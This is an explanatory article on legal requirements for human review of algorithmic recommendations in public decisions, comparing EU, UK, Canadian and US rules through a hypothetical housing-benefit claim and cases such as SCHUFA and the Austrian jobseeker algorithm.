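# Human review of AI recommendations in public decisions that affect fairness and rights

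## What human review of AI recommendations is and why governments require it

Human review of AI recommendations means that a person examines an AI system's output on an individual case, such as a score, a flag, a summary or a proposed decision. The review may happen before the result takes effect, or afterwards when someone complains. Public bodies use such systems in decisions on benefits, child protection, policing, bail and immigration, and they often promise that a person makes the final decision. In many places, the law also requires this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a Canadian federal directive and a Washington State law on facial recognition each contain a version of the requirement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) identifies 41 policy documents from around the world that mandate or recommend something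 similar.

A promise of human review can describe very different arrangements, though. A hypothetical claim for welfare benefits makes it easier to see where a person could step in.

### One claim, from form to appeal

Ruth cleans offices. Her employer pays her every four weeks, or thirteen times a year, so one calendar month usually has two paydays. This year that month is May, when she applies for a housing allowance with a monthly income limit.

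1. Ruth enters her income on an online form, and a clerk checks the entry against her payslips. The form has no field for four-weekly pay. A clerk who noticed the double payday could correct the monthly figure, and the trouble would end there.
2. Software compares the form with tax records, finds twice the usual pay and gives the claim a risk score of 81 out of 100. It also drafts a two-line summary that recommends refusal because income exceeds the limit. No official touches the file at this stage. But some months earlier a project team chose the calendar month as the unit of income, and that team could still change the outcome, for Ruth and for everyone else with her paydays.
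3. A caseworker opens the file. The score and the summary fill the screen, and the payslips are two clicks away. She can accept the recommendation, depart from it or ask Ruth for more information.
4. Software drafts the refusal letter and a team leader releases the day's batch. He could hold Ruth's letter back, but with sixty in the queue he would need a reason to look at hers.
5. Ruth appeals, and a second officer (later perhaps a tribunal) considers the claim again. This person can reverse the refusal, provided that Ruth appeals at all, and her rent has fallen due in the meantime.

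The software here is a *decision-support system*, which gives an official a score, a summary and a recommendation but does not formally decide. The caseworker's look at the file is *human review*, and so is the second officer's. If the caseworker grants the allowance against the recommendation, that is an *override*. If she clicks "refuse" without assessing the recommendation, she is *rubber-stamping* it. Citing Wagner and colleagues, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that officials may do this because they lack the time, context or skills to make a proper decision.

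A *solely automated decision* is one without meaningful human involvement, whatever the agency calls it. Involvement is meaningful when the reviewer is able and authorised to change the outcome and considers the relevant facts. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also uses meaningful involvement as the test in *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. Whether Ruth's refusal was solely automated therefore depends on what the caseworker did that day beyond clicking on the screen.

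Even a careful caseworker opens a file only after the software has selected which records count and over what period. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes this point about decision support generally in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If the caseworker then accepts the output mainly because a computer produced it (a habit known as automation bias), the EDPS regards the process as equivalent in effect to an automated one. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation".

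### Three positions for the person

Human review is one part of *human oversight*, the wider set of ways in which people monitor, correct and stop an AI system. (Usage varies. Green uses "human oversight" for a person's judgment on a single case, which is human review in the terms used here.)

A person can approve each case before the decision goes out, as Ruth's caseworker does. A person can also let the system run, watch it and intervene in exceptions, or supervise its overall performance and decide whether, when and how the agency uses it. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls similar arrangements human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Its definition of human-on-the-loop differs from the second arrangement because the person intervenes during the system's design and monitors its operation, and the definition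 does not mention exceptions.

These people see different things. The approver sees Ruth's payslips but, working one file at a time, may never notice that the same error affects every cleaner on four-weekly pay. The supervisor could notice a jump in refusals in that group and switch the system off without knowing about Ruth's case. The person who handles exceptions depends on the system to hand over the right files. The EDPS says a welfare system should pass a case to a human operator when income records conflict with declared income, which is very close to Ruth's situation. It also warns against assuming that this will happen, since a system without an explicit mechanism for escalating cases may register high uncertainty and still carry on.

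Ranking the approver above the other two would be a mistake. The European Commission considered human intervention in every decision cycle "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. It added that the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system requires.

### Equity-sensitive decisions

The case for human review is strongest in *equity-sensitive decisions*: public decisions that affect someone's rights or access to essentials, and in which officials or software may treat groups unequally. Ruth's claim is an example, because the allowance pays her rent and because people with irregular paydays may differ, as a group, from people on monthly salaries. Routing a tax office's incoming post rarely meets either condition.

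Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the algorithm used data such as age, education and work history, and the category determined how much support a person got. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that predicts the likelihood that authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and child protection staff see the prediction when they decide which reports to investigate. If poorer families appear more often in the records used for such predictions, they may be investigated more often for the same conduct.

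In criminal justice, US judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. Arrests depend partly on where police look, and Lum and Isaac, cited by Zuiderveen Borgesius, point out that police records will over-represent the groups and neighbourhoods on which officers concentrate. In immigration, a hypothetical system could select visa applications for closer checking partly by nationality. Nationality often goes together with ethnic origin, and a refusal can keep a family apart.

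### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who put a person into the process rarely state what they want that person to achieve. They list nine possible roles, including less admirable ones such as protecting jobs or simply showing that somebody did something. Five reasons for human review matter most in public decisions.

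The plainest reason to require human review is that software makes errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check. If they failed to answer, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price report that a later audit found 93% of these fraud findings to be wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. The gap between the two error rates does not cleanly measure the effect of review, because the cases that people reviewed may have differed from the others. An error rate of 44% is also terrible for a process that accuses people of fraud, even with a person involved.

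A recommendation can also follow the rules correctly and still be wrong for the individual. *Humans in the Loop* gives the example of a medical program that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but false for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Similarly, suppose Ruth missed a deadline because she was in hospital. The software would accurately record a missed deadline, and a reviewer could help only if they learned about the hospital stay and had the authority to excuse the delay.

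Preventing discrimination is a separate task, because a recommendation can fit the data well and still reproduce an unfair pattern in them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price suggest that concern about discrimination may be why EU and Colorado rules require human involvement when authorities use facial recognition, which has higher error rates for Black women than for white men.

Respect for the person is harder to define. On the strong version of the argument, letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats her as an object, and the presence of a human is valuable in itself. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite". The weaker version, that a human official can listen to Ruth's account, give her reasons and let her contest them, seems easier to defend. There is some evidence that people care about human involvement. Martin and Waldman found that people saw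 a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it, although the origin of the data (gathered for that decision, or aggregated by a third party) mattered far more to them than who or what decided.

The remaining reason is accountability, which means that somebody should have to answer for the decision. Holding an official accountable is fair when they have the power, information, judgment and time to decide, but an official who has none of these can still be blamed.

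Each of these reasons requires the reviewer to have different powers, so the same review can serve one and fail another. To correct an error, the reviewer must be able to change the result. To explain a decision, she needs to know how the system reached it but, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price note, does not need the power to change it. Ruth's caseworker might phone her, listen for twenty minutes and explain the refusal clearly. If the software does not allow the caseworker to edit the income figure, Ruth has had a respectful hearing but still cannot pay her rent. A data clerk might instead fix the figure in thirty seconds without ever speaking to Ruth, which corrects the error but gives her no hearing. A manager who signs refusals in batches gives the agency someone to hold responsible, but Ruth gets no hearing, explanation or correction.

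Correcting errors can even make treatment less equal. Suppose that software wrongly refuses 100 people in group A and 100 in group B. Reviewers find group A's explanations more believable, so they overturn 60 of the refusals in group A and 20 in group B. Wrongful refusals fall from 200 to 120, which an agency could truthfully report as a success, but group B now has 80 of them and group A has 40.

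### Rules, discretion and the right comparison

Requirements for human review reflect an argument about public officials that is much older than AI. Judges, police officers, teachers and social workers, whom the political scientist Michael Lipsky called "street-level bureaucrats", apply general policy to particular people. In Lipsky's account, which Green draws on, they should treat everyone alike, which favours fixed rules, but they should also respond to each person's circumstances, which favours discretion. Increasing one reduces the other, and no objective formula gives the right balance.

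Governments have moved back and forth between fixed rules and official discretion. US legislators passed mandatory sentencing laws partly to prevent judicial bias and make sentences uniform, and courts later gave judges much of their discretion back. AI recommendations push decisions towards rules again, since the same inputs should produce the same score, and human review restores some discretion. Policymakers hope to combine the software's consistency with the official's flexibility, but every override departs from that consistency. If one caseworker excuses a claimant's late form and a colleague refuses an identical claim, both claimants have received individual attention but unequal treatment.

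According to the discussion in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, human discretion is more likely to do harm where the quality of a decision depends mostly on accurate prediction. It is more likely to help where officials have fresh information and goals shift. Officials often misjudge when to depart from the algorithm, even when they have information that it lacks. But people whom a tool labels "high-risk" may strongly prefer that a person keep some discretion, which is a reason to value discretion apart from its effect on accuracy.

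Comparing a flawed algorithm with an ideal official, patient and unprejudiced, overstates the case for human review, because real officials can fall short of that ideal. Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite a finding by Eren and Mocan that juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. This weakens the assumption that a human decision-maker weighs everything about the person in front of them, though it does not prove that the judges decide badly or show whether a simple rule would do better.

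Officials also discriminate, and software based on their past decisions can repeat that discrimination. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications and based it on admission files from earlier years. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the program disadvantaged women and applicants with an immigrant background because the people who made the earlier selections had apparently done the same. A reviewer who shared their biases would probably have found nothing to correct.

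The proper baseline for an AI-assisted decision is what officials do without AI, including their errors and prejudices. The evidence on whether algorithms do better than officials is mixed. Green cites work by Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, but he also lists tools in courts, policing, education and welfare that had notably high error rates. Two comparisons are easy to confuse. Officials who use the software can be compared with officials who work alone, to show whether the agency should have adopted it, or with the software alone, to show whether their review adds anything. Michigan's figures are only loose evidence about the value of review, and they don't show how often the agency's staff made false accusations before MIDAS. An agency that wants to know whether its software improved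 decisions has to record its officials' errors by group before the software arrives, because afterwards it can learn this only by withholding the recommendations from some of its caseworkers.

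## When the law requires a human decision-maker

Whether the law requires a human to decide Ruth's claim depends on where she lives. In Germany or Austria, data protection law would bar a solely automated refusal unless one of a few exceptions applied. In the UK, since February 2026, the agency could usually let software refuse her claim, as long as it told her so and gave her a way to reach a person afterwards. For a Canadian federal benefit, the requirement would depend on the results of a questionnaire about how much harm the system could do.

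The laws differ mainly in what brings a system under them. The test under the EU's GDPR and its UK counterpart is how far a person took part in the decision. Under M-25-21, a White House budget office memo that binds US federal agencies, the test is how much weight the AI output carried. The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules according to a system's purpose, and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making according to the stakes. An agency that adds a caseworker may therefore escape one of these laws but remain fully subject to another.

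US states have begun to add their own rules. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, highlights Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, whose laws combine inventories of AI systems, impact assessments, central governance and human review in different ways.

| Law | What brings a system under it | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Involve a person, unless a contract, a statute or explicit consent permits automation | Applies since May 2018; amendment under negotiation |
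| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Provide safeguards; meet extra conditions for sensitive data | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Data Protection Act 2018, sections 50A–50D (UK law enforcement) | The same, but only where the effect is adverse | Provide safeguards; meet extra conditions for sensitive data | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
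| EU AI Act, Article 6 and Annex III | A system intended for a listed use, such as assessing benefit claims | Make human oversight possible and assign it, among other duties | Duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027 |
| M-25-21 (US federal) | AI output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | Follow minimum risk practices | Issued April 2025 |
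| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada, federal) | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | Assess the impact; at the two highest levels, a person takes the final decision | In effect since April 2019 |
| Montana | An AI decision or recommendation that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges | Have a responsible person review it | Enacted 2025 |
| Maryland | High-risk AI in state agencies | Keep an inventory and assess impact | Enacted 2024 |
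| Kentucky | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Follow state standards and disclose the use | Enacted 2025 |
| Texas | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a controlling factor in one | Assess risks and follow state standards | Enacted 2025 |

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it would protect Ruth even if she did not object, although the wording suggests a right that she would have to claim.

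An organisation may automate the decision under three exceptions: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A housing office has no contract with Ruth, and she can hardly consent freely when she needs the money for rent. Public bodies are therefore left with the second exception, authorisation by law.

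Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for judgement. This follows the old distinction between rules and discretion, so a machine may apply a fixed tariff, but a person has to decide what counts as hardship. It also means that the GDPR's requirement for a human decision-maker is only a default, which a parliament can remove. The GDPR itself guarantees the right to obtain human intervention when an organisation relies on a contract or consent, but when it relies on a statute, the safeguards are mostly those the statute provides.

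If Ruth's caseworker weighs the payslips and then refuses, Article 22 does not apply, even if the caseworker followed a wrong recommendation from the software.

### When a score is itself the decision

An obvious way around "solely" is to have one organisation calculate and another decide. The Court of Justice ruled on such an arrangement in December 2023, in SCHUFA Holding (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

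The court considered each condition of Article 22 in turn. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. To assess the effect on the woman, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that lenders almost always refused to lend when the score was too low. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

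Its main reason was that any other reading would leave a gap in legal protection. If only the lender had taken a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, although it knew how the score was calculated, because it was only a supplier. The lender would have had to explain a calculation it had never seen. Two organisations could therefore have divided their work in a way that left the woman without an explanation.

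The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly", and one would be hard to define by how often reviewers agree with the software. If caseworkers refuse 97 of every 100 claims that software recommends refusing, they may be accepting its recommendations without checking them, as the German lenders apparently were, or they may be reading every file and finding that the software is right 97 times. The Court of Justice did not have to distinguish between these situations because it took the German court's finding as given.

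I doubt that a public agency can escape the ruling by building its own tool. The argument for exempting such agencies is that the court described a score that passes to a third party, and its worry about missing explanations is weaker when one agency holds both the formula and the file. But the court was also concerned about circumvention, and an agency that calls its own score "preparation" can avoid Article 22 just as well as a credit bureau can. Public bodies also buy or borrow scores. If a tax authority rated Ruth's honesty and the housing office refused whenever the rating was poor, the tax authority could be the one making housing decisions under the ruling.

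### The Austrian jobseeker algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system similar to Poland's. It estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work and sorted people into three groups. People with at least a 66% chance of a short spell of employment within seven months were classed as having high prospects, those with less than a 25% chance of a longer spell within two years as having low prospects, and everyone else as in between. The AMS meant to concentrate its expensive support, such as training, on the middle group.

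The groups mattered for equality because the model used gender, age, nationality and health, among other data. In the version its developers published, being a woman lowered the estimated chance of work, and care duties lowered it further, but only for women. These estimates may have accurately described the Austrian labour market, but using them to ration training could have perpetuated the disadvantage.

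The AMS maintained that the system only assisted its counsellors, who could change a jobseeker's group and took the final decision. Austria's data protection authority disagreed and in August 2020 banned the system from the start of 2021 unless the AMS obtained a proper legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It accepted that a process in which a counsellor takes the final decision is not solely automated.

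In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. It held that the answer depended on whether the calculated chance largely determined the group in which the counsellor put the jobseeker, even if the counsellor formally had the last word. The lower court had not established this, so the case was returned to it. The Supreme Administrative Court thus applied SCHUFA within a single agency, where no separate company produced the score.

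The SCHUFA ruling changed what an agency has to prove. The AMS could previously point to its organisation chart and its instructions to staff, but after the ruling it needed evidence of how counsellors behaved, for instance when the score conflicted with a jobseeker's own account. An agency that has not yet launched its system, or has kept no records of such behaviour, has little evidence to give a court.

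### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposal. It says a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" in the three situations Article 22 already allows, whereas the current text starts from a right not to be subject to such a decision. The proposal would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision.

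AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. Defenders could answer that the list of permitted situations barely changed. But whether the law starts from a ban still matters in doubtful cases, because exceptions to a prohibition are usually interpreted narrowly.

Member states resisted the change, and by March 2026 a first draft in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, no longer contained it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, noted this with relief in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In April, the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a new version of Article 22 that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But an accompanying recital relaxes the contract test in much the way the Commission had wanted. A further draft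 dated 21 May (Council of the EU, 2026) again opens with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree and a new regulation takes effect. The dispute has mattered less to a benefits office than to a bank, because most of it concerned contracts and the Commission's text kept the exception for automation under a statute.

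### The UK moves from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under Article 22, an organisation could take a significant decision without human involvement only if an exception applied. Now it may generally do so if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards, including human intervention on request. In most cases, a person therefore becomes involved after the decision rather than before it.

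The old prohibition still applies in a reduced form to special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), an organisation may base a solely automated significant decision wholly or partly on such data only in two cases. In the first, the decision is based entirely on the person's explicit consent. In the second, the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the organisation also has a ground of substantial public interest.

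Because the rule includes the word "partly", a single health field can bring a whole decision under the stricter conditions. This applies to a disability benefit, which depends on medical evidence. Ruth's housing allowance depends on income, so the stricter conditions don't apply to it. But the rule is based on the type of data used, not the risk of unequal treatment. If four-weekly pay is more common among cleaners from one ethnic group, software can disadvantage that group without holding any data on ethnicity.

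The stricter conditions do not always require human involvement in the decision either. Public bodies are the organisations most likely to have a law that authorises automated decisions. The Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to take benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. A department that can show both such a power and a substantial public interest may be able to automate even a decision that uses health data.

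The *Data Protection Act 2018* sets parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies. These rules cover only decisions with adverse effects, and decisions using sensitive data need either explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises them. This is also one of the few areas where UK law requires human review even if nobody requests it. If telling a suspect about an automated decision would harm an investigation, the force may withhold the usual safeguards and need never tell the suspect, but a person must reconsider the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

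Ministers can make regulations, subject to approval by Parliament, specifying that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. A government under pressure to clear a backlog could in principle declare minimal review sufficient.

These safeguards apply only if there is a decision, and the ICO's draft guidance says that a system takes no decision when it merely applies a rule fixed by a person. Its example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. Ruth's income limit looks like such a rule. If software only compared her May income with the limit and refused her, the agency could argue that the officials who set the limit had made the decision and that the safeguards do not apply. (Her risk score of 81 is different because it evaluates her.) Yet the same guidance says that designing a system does not count as meaningful human involvement,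 since designers work long before anyone applies. The odd result is that a person who writes a simple rule can count as the decision-maker, but a person who builds a complicated model cannot. This distinction makes sense for payment cards but is much harder to accept for a benefit rule that mishandles calendar dates, and the ICO itself lists refusal of housing support among decisions with legal effects.

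### The AI Act's list and its exemptions

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which includes assessing eligibility for public benefits, evaluating evidence in criminal investigations and examining asylum applications. The classification still applies when a conscientious caseworker reviews the system's recommendations.

Article 6(3) does allow some listed systems to escape. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and if it does one of the following:

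- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decision-making, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating a file.

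None of these exemptions is available if the system profiles people, and this is the main limit on their use in equity-sensitive decisions. A tool that files Ruth's payslips under "income" could qualify as procedural, but the tool that gives her a fraud risk score cannot be exempt, because a risk score about a person is profiling almost by definition. This is true even if the agency calls the score preparatory and a person reads it afterwards.

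Summaries are harder to classify. The software in Ruth's case wrote a two-line summary and recommended refusal, which clearly influences the outcome. Even without the recommendation, a summary that mentions the double payday but omits the payment interval steers the caseworker just as firmly, though an agency could describe it as preparatory. The summary is also profiling if the software evaluates Ruth, for example by calling her account inconsistent, but not if it only condenses the documents. The same product could do either, depending on the file.

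The company that supplies an AI system first assesses whether the system is high-risk under the EU AI Act, and it has a commercial interest in the result. If it claims an exemption, it must document its reasons. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but the Commission missed that deadline. Such examples would help most with tools that summarise or draft text, because Article 6(3) is easier to apply to document sorting than to generated prose.

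The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not require a person to decide every claim. Suppliers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the agency must assign that task to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act comes closest to requiring a human decision-maker for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

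The EU adopted the AI part of its omnibus package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. This delayed the start of duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities longer, until August 2030, for many systems already in use. In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on automation in individual benefit decisions.

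### Stakes and influence in North America

Canada's directive applies more broadly than Article 22. It covers systems that assist federal officials as well as systems that replace them, so a department cannot avoid it by describing its software as support. The department completes a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which covers topics such as the people affected, the data and how easily a mistake could be reversed. The resulting percentage score places the system at one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III (above 50%) and IV (above 75%), a person must make the final decision.

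Of all these rules, this one ties the requirement for a human decision-maker most directly to what is at stake. Its weak point is the questionnaire, which the department fills in itself. A department that scores at least 80% of the available marks for protective measures receives a 15% deduction from its impact score. A system at 56% would then fall below 50%, and the requirement for a human final decision would no longer apply. There is a case for the deduction, since a well-tested system with good appeals is less dangerous than a careless one. But a consultation or a data audit does not give Ruth the chance to explain her case to a person.

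Under the US federal memo, an AI use is "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, even if a human oversees it. If Ruth were applying to a federal programme, and her caseworker glanced at the payslips but refused mainly because of the score, the refusal might not be solely automated in the European sense. But the score could still be a principal basis for it, in which case the memo's minimum practices would apply.

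Kentucky and Texas have similar tests for how much the AI must influence a decision. In Kentucky it must be a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and in Texas it must make the decision or be a controlling factor. A score that changed the decision by making the caseworker look harder at Ruth's income is probably a substantial factor, but it is harder to argue that it is a controlling one. Montana's test is simpler because it requires a human reviewer for any AI recommendation that could affect a person's rights, however heavily the agency relies on it.

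The EU has used the same idea in a narrower field. Its Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps, provides for human review of decisions "taken or supported by" automated systems (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*). A delivery rider is therefore protected even when a manager was involved in the decision, unlike a benefit claimant under Article 22.

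### The reward for adding a nominal reviewer

When a law's limits on automated decisions depend on whether a human was involved, agencies have a reason to make it look as though one was. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 refusals a month. Having an official spend ten seconds clicking on each takes about 28 hours of paid work, while having the official read each file for fifteen minutes takes 2,500. Only the second arrangement is likely to satisfy the law, but both have a human decision-maker on paper, so the agency may avoid Article 22 for years with the cheaper one if nobody investigates.

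The incentive is stronger under the EU rule, where adding a nominal reviewer can make a prohibited system appear lawful. In the UK, an agency can now usually admit that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards instead. This is an argument for the UK reform, because it makes it easier for agencies to be honest. But they still have a reason to claim meaningful human involvement, since doing so lets them avoid telling people about automated decisions and handling their requests for human intervention.

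The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 report on automated hiring, describes evidence that employers' scoring tools were in practice making solely automated decisions. Most of the employers examined thought that they were using decision support. They required hiring managers to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates by hand.

In one case study, a tool marked job candidates red, amber or green and gave the hiring manager their answers. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the greens, looked at some ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them, although the reds most needed a reviewer. The ICO concluded that the manager had rubber-stamped the score for the reds, which made their rejections solely automated, even though the same manager had made decisions with real human involvement about other candidates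 for the same job.

The ICO's finding shows that an organisation can sincerely believe it has a human decision-maker and be wrong, so its own description is poor evidence that it has one. We can't use the finding to estimate how often welfare agencies mislabel their systems. The ICO gives no count of the employers who behaved this way, only "most" and "frequently", and private employers choosing whom to interview have different duties from officials deciding who may receive housing support.

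The ICO has not always applied that caution to its own figures. Its draft impact assessment notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because those systems retain some human involvement. It also cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they check its outputs. Given the recruitment findings, the labels cannot support that inference, because some of those systems presumably have careful reviewers and others have a manager who only glances at the red ratings.

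Both SCHUFA and the ICO's guidance try to close this loophole by looking at how a decision is made rather than what it is called. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. It also wants human involvement to come before the decision takes effect, and wants organisations to keep a record of that involvement. Spatola, drawing on Ruschemeier and Hondrich, objects that the distinction between automated and human decisions is itself too simple because of automation bias.

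Laws based on influence or stakes are harder to avoid by adding a token caseworker, but each has its own loophole. A supplier can call a summary preparatory, a department can score its system at 49%, and an agency can describe a decisive score as one factor among many. Montana's rule is the hardest to avoid by describing a system differently, though a ten-second click might satisfy it on paper unless a court holds that "review" means more.

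## What the reviewer must know and be able to do

A caseworker who clicks "refuse" after ten seconds has not reviewed Ruth's claim in any useful sense, but it is harder to say exactly what she should have done instead. The UK regulator has made one of the more concrete attempts. According to the draft guidance that the ICO published in March 2026, human involvement is meaningful when the person:

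- assesses the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
- is able to influence the outcome;
- has the discretion and authority to alter it;
- has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria are provisional. They reflect how the regulator currently reads the law, and a court could read it differently. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expected final guidance that summer. In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) also describes a statutory code of practice on the same subject as forthcoming.

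### Why spot checks are not enough

The ICO expects the reviewer to meet the criteria for every decision about a person, so it rejects occasional spot checks. If an official carefully checks 1,000 out of 10,000 refusals, the other 9,000 remain solely automated.

Spot checks can still be useful. Suppose the double payday caused 200 of the 10,000 refusals. A random tenth would contain about 20 of them, which might be enough for an alert auditor to notice that they all involve four-weekly pay. But the other 180 people would have lost their allowance in the meantime. The EDPS notes in its 2025 report on human oversight that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect and leaves people outside the sample exposed to errors, especially if the system performs worse for their group. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

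### Timing

Review has to happen before the agency applies the decision to the person. For Ruth, that means before the team leader releases the letter. Her appeal comes too late to make the refusal a human decision, even if the appeal officer studies the claim more closely than anyone else.

An agency can easily miss this deadline, because a provisional measure may already be a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over events between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that software had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Many of the deactivations were temporary, but drivers lost their income from Uber during them. CNIL, the French authority that had received the drivers' complaint,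 reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its policies include human reviews.

If the reasoning is upheld on appeal, a benefits office that automatically stops Ruth's payments "pending review" would struggle to argue that the real decision comes later. Similarly, if police arrest someone a system picked out, then release them after checking, the person has still spent time in custody.

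Timing is the easiest condition to prove, because an agency can show when the reviewer opened the file, when she recorded a decision and when the payment stopped. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) tells organisations to record, as part of their data protection impact assessment, how far a person is involved and at what stage.

Some agencies do not have even this information. The Dutch tax administration uses more than 100 tools to select cases for extra attention. According to *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), an annex to a letter from the Dutch data protection authority, the administration reported human involvement for over three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%. It did not know whether humans were involved for a small number of tools. The authority replied that the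 administration still had to establish whether the reported involvement was meaningful. It added that selection may have significant consequences for a taxpayer only after meaningful human involvement, such as a proper manual check of the return.

### Authority

A reviewer needs permission to change the result and a practical way to do it, such as a means of editing Ruth's income figure.

Client advisers using Poland's jobseeker algorithm had formal authority to change its classifications. But the EDPS reports that they lacked clear guidelines on when and how to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

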